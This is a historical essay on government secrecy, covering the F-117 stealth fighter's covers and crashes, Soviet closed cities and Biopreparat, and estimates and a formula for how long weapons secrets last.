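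The stealth program's existence became public less than two years after the Senior Trend contract. In August 1980, Schemmer reported in *Armed Forces Journal* that the United States had been testing several kinds of stealth aircraft since early 1978, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that only a few dozen government officials knew the details.

On August 22, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed the technology existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown’s “Invisible” Aircraft* (2006) reprints much of what he said. He blamed recent leaks and said more people had learned of the program as it grew and as Congress debated a new bomber. Perry added that annual funding had grown to 100 times its level when the effort accelerated in 1977, so officials had needed to brief more people.

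Perry then described "a new security line". The Pentagon would keep protecting the techniques that made aircraft hard to detect, how well each technique worked, the characteristics of particular aircraft, and each program's funding and schedule. Brown said the aircraft's appearance would also remain secret for as long as possible, although he doubted officials could keep everything hidden once the aircraft were in service.

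President Carter was running for reelection, and critics accused his administration of revealing a military secret to make him look strong on defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* reported another suspicion, that officials wanted to head off a push in Congress for a bomber that used conventional technology. Brown rejected the criticism, and in September he said that confirming the program was meant to hide its details (Burt, *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details*, 1980). A House subcommittee investigated the leaks, but a White House aide refused to appear, on Carter's orders (The Washington Post, *White House Aide Declines to Testify on Stealth Leaks*, 1980).

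Schemmer's article is evidence against the claim that leaks alone forced the announcement. He reported that Brown was expected to release some details soon after the magazine went to press, so the plan to speak probably predated his story. Earlier leaks could still have prompted that plan.

Brown's announcement may have helped the Soviet Union. CIA analysts concluded in 1984 that the Soviets had probably stepped up stealth research in the early 1980s because of strong American interest in the subject. Their conclusion doesn't show how much the Soviets learned from Brown rather than the press. But he did not reveal that Lockheed was already building a fighter, and most of the public discussion was about a bomber.

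### Hiding a unit in plain sight

The Air Force recruited its first F-117 pilots without telling them what they would fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) follows one of them, Major Al Whitley. In the fall of 1980 he received an order to report to a room at Nellis Air Force Base, near Las Vegas. A colonel checked his identity card at the door and asked whether he would stay at Nellis to fly the A-7, an aging attack jet. Whitley had to answer before leaving the room, without discussing it with his wife.

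Whitley accepted and joined a new unit called the 4450th Tactical Group. Its members believed they would be testing electronics for the A-7. A few months later a senior officer showed him drawings of the F-117 and a photograph of a model. The unit read its pilots in one at a time, as someone senior decided each was ready, which gave commanders a chance to observe them before trusting them with the secret. Outside the unit, the only person at Nellis who knew its real mission was the general in charge of the base's fighter weapons center.

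The A-7s gave the unit a cover story and also served as trainers because their cockpits resembled the F-117's. Pilots typically spent about six months practicing F-117 flight patterns in them. The A-7 flights would have been useful to the Air Force even without the need for a cover, which made them more convincing than the U-2's weather research.

The Air Force had another cover story ready in case anyone saw the F-117 itself. The service was secretly flying Soviet MiG fighters in Nevada, and retired General David Goldfein told Air & Space Forces Magazine that officials would have explained a sighting as part of that program. According to Roadrunners Internationale, an aviation history site, the F-117's number also came from the MiG program, because F-117 pilots logged their flights under the next number in the series used for the Soviet aircraft.

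In May 1984 an Air Force general, Robert Bond, died in the crash of what the Pentagon called a "specially modified test craft". Some people guessed it was a stealth aircraft, but within days Pentagon sources indicated it was a MiG. The MiG explanation drew attention away from the F-117 but exposed part of the program meant to hide it.

### Life at Tonopah

The Air Force based the aircraft at Tonopah Test Range, about 160 miles north of Las Vegas. It had used the site for training in the Second World War and then largely abandoned it. For the new base, it bought used buildings from a California oil-drilling site for $1.5 million. It later built 54 hangars and housing for about 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians. The aircraft arrived from Lockheed at night inside C-5 transport planes.

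Whitley made the unit's first flight in an F-117 on October 15, 1982. The unit flew the aircraft only at night from then until November 1988. In the early years, work often began an hour after sunset so that nobody could see or photograph the plane. A recent Air & Space Forces Magazine article puts this night-only period at eight years, but the two dates are only about six years apart.

Most staff lived near Las Vegas, flew to Tonopah on chartered airliners every Monday and returned at the end of the week. They could not tell their families where they had been. Whitley's wife learned what he did from the television news on the day the Pentagon revealed the aircraft, after about five years of weekly absences, and even then he could only nod. By 1990 the airline was making 300 flights a month. Thousands of relatives and many workers at Nellis knew that something secret was happening in the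 desert, so secrecy depended on them not asking about it or not talking.

The Air Force also passed up chances to use the plane. According to Richelson, it nearly sent F-117s to attack Libya in 1986, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal that they existed. The F-117 was first used in combat in Panama in December 1989, more than a year after the disclosure.

### The crash near Bakersfield

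Major Ross Mulhare took off from Tonopah at 1:13 a.m. on July 11, 1986, for a training flight over California. *When the Classified Crashes…*, an article on the aviation history site Check-Six, describes the flight. His F-117 carried radar reflectors so that civilian controllers could see it, and its transponder identified it to radar as an A-7. About half an hour later it disappeared from radar. It had hit a hillside about 15 miles northeast of Bakersfield, well outside the restricted land in Nevada, killing Mulhare.

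The crash started a 150-acre brush fire, and about 100 firefighters responded. The Air Force declared the site a national security area and banned civilian aircraft from flying over it below 8,500 feet. Guards with M-16 rifles blocked the roads, and reporters couldn't get within four miles. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Believed to Have Crashed* reported that officers had ordered local officials to say nothing. Firefighters had to sign secrecy agreements, according to The X-Hunters, a group that studies aircraft crash sites. The Air Force first sent an accident team from Nellis, but recalled it after learning that the plane was classified, and sent one from the F-117 unit instead.

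The blackout made it obvious that the Air Force was hiding something, and reporters already believed that a stealth fighter called the F-19 existed. An investigator for a House subcommittee that was looking into alleged security leaks about the fighter at Lockheed told a newspaper, "It is clearly the F-19 that crashed." Air Force officials replied that the plane was not an F-19, which they could say without lying because its designation was F-117A.

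Cleanup crews worked at the site until early August. The X-Hunters' *A Lonely Monument* says that the last helicopter left on August 6 and that a television crew landed there two days later. According to Check-Six, the Air Force ended the closure on August 11. Visitors found debris still scattered in the canyon. A rumor spread that the Air Force had planted pieces of an older jet to mislead them, but there seems to be no evidence for it.

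### The crash of 1987 and tired pilots

On October 14, 1987, Major Michael Stewart died when his F-117 crashed on the Nellis range. The Air Force released only his name and home base, but unnamed Pentagon officials said the next day that he had been flying a stealth fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AF Gives Few Details on Crash of Secret Plane* (1987). This time there was no fire outside the range and there were no civilians to keep quiet, but officials who knew the secret disclosed it.

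*The Black Jet* attributes both accidents mainly to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way the aircraft is pointing. The layout of the cockpit instruments contributed. Mulhare's aircraft was diving steeply with its engines running, and he had not tried to eject. According to Dreamland Resort, a website about Area 51, Stewart was flying on a moonless night over a range with no ground lights.

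StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001), a military news column, blames fatigue for both crashes instead. The two explanations are compatible, since a tired pilot is more likely to misread the instruments or miss a warning. The evidence of fatigue is stronger for Mulhare. Check-Six reports that he had told another pilot he was increasingly tired and "just couldn't shake it". He crashed early on a Friday, at the end of a week of night work. There is no similar account of Stewart's condition.

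The unit's schedule made fatigue likely. Pilots worked at night during the week and returned to their families' daytime schedule on weekends, so they had to readjust every Monday. Colonel Tony Tolin, the wing's commander in 1990, said pilots flew only one mission on Monday nights because he couldn't be sure they had rested. The base locked its dormitories and blacked out the windows so crews could sleep during the day. It isn't clear how many of these precautions were in place in 1986.

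F-117 pilots had to practice at night because they would fight then, but secrecy meant that new pilots also had to make their first flights in the dark, in a single-seat aircraft that at first had no simulator. Once the plane was public, they could learn to fly it in daylight, which Tolin said was "a lot easier". *The Black Jet* described three accidents in nine years as one of the Air Force's best safety records. It gave no flying hours, however, and in a fleet this small a few losses could mean a poor accident rate.

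### What reporters got right

By the time of the first fatal crash, reporters knew a good deal about the fighter. The British writer Bill Sweetman had already suggested in his book *Stealth Aircraft* that it flew from the Nellis and Tonopah ranges. Soon after the crash, the *Washington Post* estimated the size of the fleet, and the *Sacramento Bee* described the base. Compared with later official information, the reporting was uneven.

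| Published | What reporters said | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| By 1986 | The aircraft was called the F-19 | It was the F-117A |
| By July 1986 | Two to four had crashed in Nevada | One F-117 had crashed, as had both Have Blue demonstrators |
| Soon after July 1986 | About 50 were ready for combat | About half that number |
| October 1987 | About 50 were at a secret base and flew only at night | Lockheed had delivered 52 by November 1988, and the unit did fly only at night |

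The model company Testor's also sold a kit based on guesses about the aircraft. The National Interest's *F-117 Nighthawk* mentions the kit among the products of the speculation surrounding the 1986 crash.

The A-7 cover failed soon after the 1987 crash, when an A-7 also crashed. Reporters found that its pilot belonged to the 4450th Tactical Group, which they had already identified as Mulhare's unit. They also noticed that the group seemed to have the only A-7s left in the active Air Force, and some experts guessed that stealth pilots flew them to practice daytime attacks. The cover had depended on nobody connecting the two accidents, which reporters could do because the Air Force routinely named pilots who died.

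In 1988, a group of Lockheed workers drew more attention to the aircraft by suing the company, claiming that secret materials used on the production line had made them ill.

### Why the Pentagon went public

The Pentagon planned to reveal the fighter in early October 1988, about five weeks before the presidential election. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, protested to Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci that this would expose classified information for political gain, according to *High Invisibility*, a Los Angeles Times editorial. The Pentagon canceled the briefing, and the Air Force denied that it had ever planned one. The newspaper pointed out that Democrats had faced the same accusation over stealth in 1980.

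The Pentagon announced the F-117 on November 10, 1988, two days after the election and nearly ten years after the Senior Trend contract. Pentagon spokesman Dan Howard said the Air Force needed to fly the aircraft in daylight so that it could train with other units, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* (1988). Unnamed officials also cited the unveiling of the B-2 bomber, planned for November 22. According to *The Secret Doings at Tonopah*, the department could also no longer justify the cost of total secrecy because so much was already public.

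Daylight training is the most convincing of these reasons because it explains why officials did not just leave the press to speculate. A squadron that could fly only at night, and could not tell other units what it was, would be hard to fit into a war plan. Daytime flights began within weeks of the disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift*.

Howard confirmed the aircraft's name, maker, base and crashes, but not its cost, size, speed, materials or combat role. He released a single photograph, which officials had chosen because it distorted the aircraft's shape. Most outside estimates of the wing angle from that photograph were badly wrong. Then, on May 1, 1989, *Aviation Week* published a photograph taken with a telephoto lens near Edwards Air Force Base. It showed the whole outline, including the wing angle, according to Aviation Week's *From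 The Archives*. The aircraft's shape had stayed secret for less than six months after it began flying by day.

In April 1990 the Pentagon released the F-117's costs and dimensions, along with more photographs. Officials hoped that openness would build support for black programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Tab* (1990). The B-2's price had shocked members of Congress, who were pressing for information on other secret projects. On April 21 two F-117s landed at Nellis in front of a crowd that included pilots' families, most of whom had never seen the aircraft up close.

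### Which secrets lasted

Goldfein recalled that officials had expected to keep the F-117 secret for only a year or two. Its existence was an open secret by July 1986, about five years after the first flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the secret held until the 1990 unveiling, but this is true only of some details, such as the cost, and unofficial estimates of that had already circulated.

The fighter's shape was better protected. In August 1985 U.S. intelligence agencies produced a Top Secret estimate of how the Soviet Union might respond to stealth. It included a drawing of the fighter's possible design, copied from *Aviation Week*, which Richelson notes was considerably wrong. He suggests the Air Force may have kept its information even from the analysts studying the threat to its aircraft.

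Firefighters, relatives, factory workers and congressional staff could all reveal that the F-117 existed, but as long as it flew in the dark, only people allowed near it could see its shape.

Officials kept the F-117's performance secret longest. In April 1990 they still refused to say how visible the aircraft was on radar, how far it could fly or what weapons it could carry. When F-117s flew to the Persian Gulf later that year, the Air Force did not give the tanker crews the aircraft's refueling data. Pilots could not be sure how well stealth would work against Iraqi radar until the war began in January 1991. They flew about 1,300 missions in the war without losing an aircraft. The first F-117 lost in combat went down over Serbia in 1999.

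## Soviet closed cities and secret design bureaus

The Soviet Union relied much more on confining people than the U.S. Air Force did with the F-117, which it hid at a remote base whose staff flew home every weekend. Soviet authorities kept some weapons designers in prison, moved others with their families into fenced towns, and withheld the names of the most important ones from the public.

### Prison design bureaus

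In 1929 the Soviet secret police put imprisoned aircraft engineers to work in a Moscow jail. One of them, Nikolai Polikarpov, helped design a fighter that flew the next year. During Stalin's mass arrests in the late 1930s the police set up more of these workshops, which prisoners called *sharashkas*. Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, led the design of the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner. The rocket engineer Sergei Korolev spent months in a gold-mining camp before the police moved him to Tupolev's bureau, and he was not released until 1944.

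In the design bureaus staffed by prisoners, the police knew where each designer slept, whom he met and what he wrote down. These prisoners ate better than those in the labor camps and could hope for early release if their design worked. Alexander Solzhenitsyn worked in a prison institute near Moscow that was developing secure telephones. He called his novel about it *The First Circle*, after the mildest part of Dante's hell.

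The police had arrested most of the engineers in these bureaus on invented political charges, and the state then found that it still needed them. That need, rather than secrecy, was probably the main reason for the bureaus. They closed after Stalin died in 1953.

### Arzamas-16

In 1946 the Soviet government chose Sarov, a small monastery town about 230 miles east of Moscow, as the place to design its first atomic bomb. Officials took the town off maps and gave it a series of false names. The best known was Arzamas-16, which made it sound like a postal district of Arzamas, a real town some distance away. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), the government built dozens of closed cities in the two decades after the war and removed the secret nuclear ones from documents as well as maps.

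The Moscow Times' *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City* described the entrance to Arzamas-16 in the 1990s. A sign at the junction marked the road as a dead end, but the road led to a brick guard post and a double barbed-wire fence. Residents had to show a pass to get in. In compensation, shops in closed cities stocked food that was scarce elsewhere, and families could get good housing sooner.

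Sarov had about 92,000 people at the 2010 census. Many residents of a town that size are children, teachers or shop workers, who never handle secrets but still live behind the fence. Outsiders can enter legally by taking a job or marrying a resident, according to a Russian magazine article translated by the Federation of American Scientists, and some climb through holes in the fence.

The fence did little to stop theft by people who were allowed inside. Guards caught two men stealing uranium there three days before the Moscow Times reporter arrived.

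### Numbers instead of names

Officials also hid workplaces by numbering them. The economic historian Mark Harrison, in *Secret Leviathan* (2023), dates the first central list of 56 numbered defense plants to 1927. The press later rarely mentioned these factories, and then only by number. Research institutes used post office box numbers, so an engineer could tell a neighbor that he worked at a "post box" and say nothing else.

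Numbering the factories did not keep them completely secret. The British economist Julian Cooper compiled a register of secret factories from Soviet newspapers, which sometimes reported that the director of a numbered factory had received a medal.

The Soviet government also kept the names of its chief designers secret. Korolev led the design of the rockets that launched the first satellite in 1957 and carried Yuri Gagarin into space in 1961. Newspapers called him only the "Chief Designer" until he died in January 1966, when an obituary gave his name. Western reporters had credited the first satellite to Leonid Sedov, a scientist who attended conferences abroad. In the United States, the public could know that Kelly Johnson designed aircraft for Lockheed, but the government hid which ones.

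### First departments and access permits

From 1922 every Soviet enterprise, office and institute had a secret department to hold its classified papers. The government renamed these "first departments" in 1965. Communist Party members staffed them, and the secret police, known from 1954 as the KGB, supervised them. Employees had to return secret papers to the department's safes at the end of each day.

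Each grade of document required a matching access permit. "Secret" covered material whose loss could harm one agency, and "top secret" covered material whose loss could harm the state. Some top secret papers were also labeled "of special importance". The KGB decided who received a permit at each grade. A refusal could end a career because most positions of responsibility involved secret papers.

The KGB had little evidence of what people believed. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017) examines its 1972 records from the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys, which listed 128 pieces of compromising evidence against 79 people in senior jobs. Only three concerned current suspicious behavior. Most of the rest concerned family background or things done during or soon after the war. American adjudicators, by contrast, must consider how recent a problem is. The KGB's method would have missed a disloyal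 person with a respectable family.

Managers sometimes ignored the results. The same records listed ten people who had been refused a permit but still held the job that required one.

### How much paper it took

*Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison 2013) describes how Soviet offices tracked secret documents from typing to burning. Typists recorded the number of copies, clerks logged each copy when it left one office and when it reached the next, and two officials signed a certificate when they burned it. Important offices counted all their secret papers every month, compared with once a year for Top Secret special access documents in the United States.

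The logs and certificates were also secret, so clerks had to track them too. When one KGB department in Lithuania changed hands in 1965, the inventory listed about 1,400 pages of ordinary files and 2,600 pages of correspondence ledgers.

Suppose each secret page requires a third of a page of tracking records. Those records are also secret, so they require another ninth of a page, and so on. The total is half a page of tracking records for each original page (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2), so a third of all the paper is tracking records.

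Harrison found almost exactly this proportion in the Lithuanian KGB's archive, where 34 percent of the 1,003 management files opened between 1954 and 1982 concerned the tracking of secret documents. Police work, the next largest category, accounted for 20 percent. In 1973 the agency's offices, excluding its first department, sent or received 1.3 million secret items. The agency had about 1,200 employees, so this was roughly four items per person every working day.

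For comparison, Harrison estimated that in 2010 the three American departments that create most secrets spent 3.1 percent as much on protecting classified information as on staff for their main work. This suggests that the Soviet burden was about ten times heavier, but the comparison is rough because the Soviet figure is a count of files, the American one is a sum of money, and they are decades apart.

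The Soviet figure also doesn't measure working time directly, since a ledger entry may take seconds while an investigation into a missing page could take hours. Clerks probably destroyed many old ledgers, so the true share of files could be higher than 34 percent. But a secret police agency presumably handled more secrets than, say, a ministry of light industry, so Harrison does not apply the figure to the whole government.

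### When officials became afraid to share

In June 1947 Stalin introduced severe punishments for officials who accidentally disclosed state secrets. *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs* (Harrison, 2012) studies the effect on the labor camps, whose locations were secret. A camp needed food, fuel, railway deliveries and a bank, but under the new law its commandant could not order supplies without committing a crime, because an order revealed that the camp existed.

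Commandants complained in writing to their superiors, which made the superiors partly responsible for the problem. Senior officials set up committees and consulted one another for years without adopting any solution. Business slowed but continued because everyone found ways around the rules until the fear faded. In March 1948, officials made matters worse by classifying the new instructions for handling secret papers as top secret, so people with access only to "secret" documents could go to prison for breaking rules they were not allowed to read.

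The camps were an extreme case, but any secret workshop that buys ordinary goods has a similar problem. The CIA handled it by briefing a few people at the company that made the U-2's altimeters. After 1947, Soviet officials could not safely make such exceptions to secrecy, so they spent their time protecting themselves.

### Harrison's case that secrecy weakened the state

Harrison argues that secrecy reduced state capacity, the ability to make decisions and have them carried out. A dictatorship can look decisive because secrecy hides its delays. Officials spent time on tracking and self-protection, the KGB blocked capable people for poor reasons, and managers used secrecy to hide their mistakes. In the 1930s, arms manufacturers refused to tell the defense ministry what weapons cost to make, saying this was a military secret. Because the law required them to charge cost plus a fixed margin,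 the ministry could not check whether their prices were legal.

Eventually even Soviet leaders did not know how much they were spending on defense. In 1980 the published defense budget was 17.1 billion rubles, while the CIA estimated 94 billion. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government tried to calculate the true total in the late 1980s, the result was too low to be credible because hidden subsidies had kept weapons prices far below their real cost. One official proposed inventing a plausible number. In 1989 Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion rubles, which was below most Western estimates, and it is unclear how his staff arrived at it.

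Harrison argues that Soviet rulers wanted to stay in power and accepted a less effective government in return for a safer one, so he doesn't conclude that the system was irrational. In his view, a little secrecy strengthens a state but too much weakens it. In a review of *Secret Leviathan*, the economist Anders Åslund disputes that a little secrecy helps, pointing out that the Nordic countries have had very open governments since the 18th century and are among the most capable in the world. But the Nordic countries still keep military secrets, so their success shows that a government can be mostly open, not that secrecy is useless.

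Harrison's argument is weakest when applied to weapons, because the Soviet Union built atomic bombs, missiles and satellites under these rules. Secret projects had first claim on scarce money, materials and engineers, which could have outweighed the extra paperwork. The costs may have fallen mostly on the rest of the economy.

### What the science cities left behind

The Soviet government also created "science cities", towns devoted to research, some of them closed. *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) compares these cities today with places that were similar when the government founded the cities. The science cities are now more innovative and productive, have more highly skilled workers and pay them more. Differences in public spending do not explain the gap, which the paper attributes to people and firms that stayed and to the benefits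 of having many skilled people in one place.

The government chose the sites largely for political and military reasons, according to an earlier version of the paper by Schweiger and colleagues. This makes the comparison more convincing, because places that were already likely to prosper might have done well anyway.

This is good evidence that concentrating scientists can have lasting benefits, but not that fences and secrecy helped. The study measures the effect on the cities, and many of their skilled workers came from elsewhere, so some of the gain could have come at the expense of other towns.

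Some closed cities struggled after the Soviet Union collapsed. Sarov's weapons plant was closing, and *New Opportunities for Russia's Closed Cities*, from the American nuclear-threat-reduction nonprofit NTI, warned that thousands of unemployed workers could give terrorists access to nuclear materials or knowledge. NTI helped pay for new civilian businesses. Isolation had made it harder for these workers to find other jobs, and it still raises costs for ordinary businesses. A bookshop owner in Sarov told Russian Life (2020) that his suppliers could not drive in, so he had to hire another truck to meet them at the checkpoint.

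### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, banned the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet government nevertheless built a large new research organization, Biopreparat, to develop them. The National Security Archive dates its construction to the mid-1970s. Biopreparat could operate openly, unlike Arzamas-16, because the government presented it as a civilian enterprise.

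Western governments had reason to be suspicious by 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The victims lived downwind of a military biological facility, which was not part of Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but being right about one military site would not have revealed Biopreparat's network of supposedly civilian ones.

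In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain while visiting France. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, published in The Irish Times after his death, recounted his description of laboratories that employed several thousand scientists and technicians. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The program's cover had therefore hidden its scale for about 15 years.

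Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. The Independent reported that his account matched Pasechnik's. Two men from one organization could share the same mistakes, and the cover of Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), says that he ran the program, although he was its deputy head. But internal Soviet documents show the leadership debating how to continue the cover-up after Pasechnik's defection, according to the History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Russia also admitted the program under President Boris Yeltsin.

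American and British leaders protested to Moscow in private, and the public learned much later. The Spectator (1993) was the first British publication to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected.

Confinement might have prevented the first defection. Pasechnik reportedly had not been allowed to travel abroad before, and he defected at one of his first opportunities. But his institute was supposedly civilian and would have looked suspicious if its director had never met foreign scientists or suppliers, so maintaining its cover required some outside contact, which allowed him to defect.

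### Compared with the American method

American programs mostly restrict what people know, while the Soviet system also restricted where they could live and travel. An F-117 mechanic's wife did not know where he worked but could live where she liked, whereas workers' families in Arzamas-16 lived inside the city's fence. The contrast was smaller in the 1940s, when American bomb scientists and their families lived behind guarded gates at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The government opened the town in 1957.

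The burden also fell on different people. American taxpayers paid for Tonopah's housing and weekly flights, and families put up with the absences. Soviet taxpayers paid too, and shoppers elsewhere had less to buy because the goods sent to closed cities came out of a limited supply. After 1991, much of the burden fell on the residents because their towns had been built around a single employer.

Both countries needed to recruit good people. The F-117 unit asked pilots to volunteer without telling them what they would fly. The Soviet Union recruited first by arrest, and later by offering housing, food, interesting work and money for research. Pasechnik reportedly received an unlimited budget to set up his laboratory. As a side effect of these privileges, Harrison found, Lithuanian firms sought connections with secure facilities to get a share of their supplies, then requested higher permits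 for managers so that they could visit. Any isolated site for AI research would also need to offer people a good reason to move there.

Fences and omission from maps hid the closed cities much better from Soviet citizens than from American intelligence. A U-2 photographed the nuclear complex at another closed city, near Tomsk, in August 1957, and Corona satellites could photograph such places regularly from 1960. A reactor or a new town in a forest is easy to see from above. Biopreparat's weapons work was harder to identify in photographs, because a building that makes vaccines can look the same as one that makes anthrax.

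## How long weapons secrets have lasted

Biopreparat hid its weapons work from Western governments for about 15 years. Those governments then kept what they had learned from the public for several more, so how long the secret lasted depends on whose ignorance we measure. It also depends on what the rival was trying to find out. For any weapon, four dates are worth keeping apart:

- when a rival learns that the program exists;
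- when the rival learns the key idea that makes the weapon work;
- when the rival can build the weapon itself;
- when the public is told.

The theory behind a weapon, the existence of the program and the means to copy it can become known in any order. Soviet physicists had published the theory behind stealth before Lockheed used it, and a rival may know about a program for years without being able to copy it. Knowing that a program exists can also be valuable to a rival. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) quotes the stealth engineer Alan Brown as saying that secrecy also keeps an adversary from knowing that someone has solved a problem.

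### Ten programs compared

The rival in this table is the Soviet Union in most rows, Germany for Chain Home (Britain's early-warning radar network), and the United States and Britain for Biopreparat. A blank means there is no well-established date, sometimes because the event never happened.

| Program | Work began | Rival knew it existed | Rival had the key idea | Rival could build it | Public told |
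|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home radar | 1930s | | 1904 | By 1940 | |
| Atomic bomb | 1942 | During the war | By 1945 | 1949 | 1945 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1950 | 1950 | | 1955 | 1950 |
| U-2 | 1954 | 1956 | By 1960 | | 1960 |
| Camera balloons | | 1956 | 1956 | | 1956, by Moscow |
| Corona | 1958 | By 1963 | By 1958 | By 1963 | 1995 |
| A-12 spy plane | 1960 | By 1964 | | | 1964, in part |
| Biopreparat | Mid-1970s | 1989 | | | 1990s |
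| F-117 | 1978 | By 1986 | 1962 | | 1988 |
| B-2 | 1981 | By 1986 | | | By 1986 |

"By" marks the latest likely date. Governments rarely announce what their spies have found, so the dates for rivals often come from public events. For example, American reporters were describing the F-117 by 1986, but Soviet intelligence may have known about it earlier.

Chain Home and the F-117 both depended on ideas that were already public. Heinrich Hertz discovered in the 1880s that objects reflect radio waves, and another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, demonstrated a practical radar in 1904. According to Brow, Britain managed to hide how much its air defense depended on the Chain Home network, even from the radar operators. The Luftwaffe's intelligence chief never mentioned the system as a threat before the Battle of Britain. For stealth, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, from Georgetown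 University's research center CSET, explains that an aircraft's shape mattered more than radar-absorbing materials, and that physicists had long studied how waves bend around objects.

The Soviet Union got the design of the atomic bomb by spying. Brow credits Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who worked for Moscow, with giving the Soviets at least two years' notice of the plutonium bomb. They first tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, much sooner than American leaders had expected.

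A rival can also end an advantage by learning to defeat a weapon it can't build, as Soviet missile crews did with the U-2 in 1960. Brow dates the end of the American lead in stealth to 2002, by which time China and Russia were developing defenses to keep American forces at a distance, and not to the loss of one F-117 over Serbia in 1999. The 2002 date is approximate, because he takes it from the year an American think tank first published papers on those defenses. He also attributes part of the lead's length to the collapse of the Soviet Union, so secrecy alone doesn't explain it.

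### The 1970 task force

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on science, set up a Task Force on Secrecy. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it. The other members were Alexander Flax, William McMillan, William McLean, Marshall Rosenbluth, Jack Ruina, Robert Sproull, Gerald Tape and Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. They consulted Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, and the physicists Luis Alvarez and Eugene Wigner, among others.

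The task force's July 1970 report gives two different versions of its estimate. The summary says that classified information is unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it is more reasonable to assume others will learn it in as little as one. In its answers to the Pentagon's questions, the task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year where the information is vital. The report includes no data or calculation to support either version.

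The members argued that a capable group can often make a discovery independently once it decides the discovery is worth pursuing, and that a determined adversary can usually get through the secrecy of an open society. They said that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb could work. They also said that neither Britain nor China had been "long delayed" in developing hydrogen weapons. That is questionable for China, which tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, about 15 years after the first American test, though less than three years after its own first atomic bomb.

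The task force therefore wanted research and early development to be mostly open. It proposed concentrating secrecy on detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, the kind of information companies treat as trade secrets. Once a weapon was in service, secrecy would be relaxed except for information about the weapon's weaknesses. Most classified documents would have a time limit of one to five years. The task force thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent and protect the rest better.

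It was particularly doubtful about special access, which it thought would more often than not seriously impede difficult technical programs by keeping out capable people. It concluded that officials should never have applied special access to Eighth Card, one case it examined.

Other experienced people disagreed about the time scale. *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook republished by the Federation of American Scientists, collects some of their opinions. The military journalist Hanson Baldwin thought no military secret could last long. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, said this flew "in the face of the facts" and cited a submarine detection method that the United States had kept secret for years. John Foster, the Pentagon research chief when the task force did its work, told the Senate in 1974 that there could be no "magic formula" for how long to keep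 information about a piece of equipment classified.

### How the estimate holds up

The estimate is fairly accurate for how long a rival takes to learn that a program exists. Soviet officials knew about the U-2 less than two years after President Eisenhower approved it. They knew about the A-12 spy plane within about four years of the contract, Corona within about five and the atomic bomb sooner than that. Discovery may have taken up to eight years for the F-117, and it took about 15 for Biopreparat, a Soviet program.

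Copying a secret weapon took longer than learning that it existed. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about seven years after the Manhattan Project began, and it tested a comparable weapon about five years after President Truman's 1950 order to develop the hydrogen bomb. It had working photographic satellites within about five years of Corona's approval. There is no sign that it built an equivalent of the A-12 or the F-117 that quickly. Technical details could also stay secret after a program became known. Nearly 12 years after the F-117 contract, officials were still refusing to say how visible the aircraft was to radar.

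Secrecy doesn't account for all of these delays, because a rival needs time to absorb information and build things even when nothing is classified. *Security Classification of Information* defines the benefit of classification as the extra time beyond that baseline. The extra time ends when the rival discovers the information independently, someone reveals it by mistake, a spy or leaker passes it on, or the government releases it. Nobody knows the baseline for most of the programs in the table, so the dates can't show how many years secrecy added.

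The table also leaves out any program that is still secret, so it understates how long secrets last, by an unknown amount. It may overstate how long current programs can stay secret, because all ten programs in it began before engineers kept most of their work on networked computers. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued in 2015 that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. Its main example was the theft of 22 million people's records from the government's personnel office, which is weak evidence about a well-guarded weapons compartment.

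### A formula for exposure

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but his formula could apply to any secret that many people share.

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does so in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The chance that the secret has come out by year t is then:

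1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

With p at 4 in a million and 10,000 people, the yearly rate is about 0.039, so the chance over ten years is 1 − exp(−0.39), or about 32 percent. With 1,000 people, the yearly rate is about 0.004 and the chance over ten years is about 4 percent.

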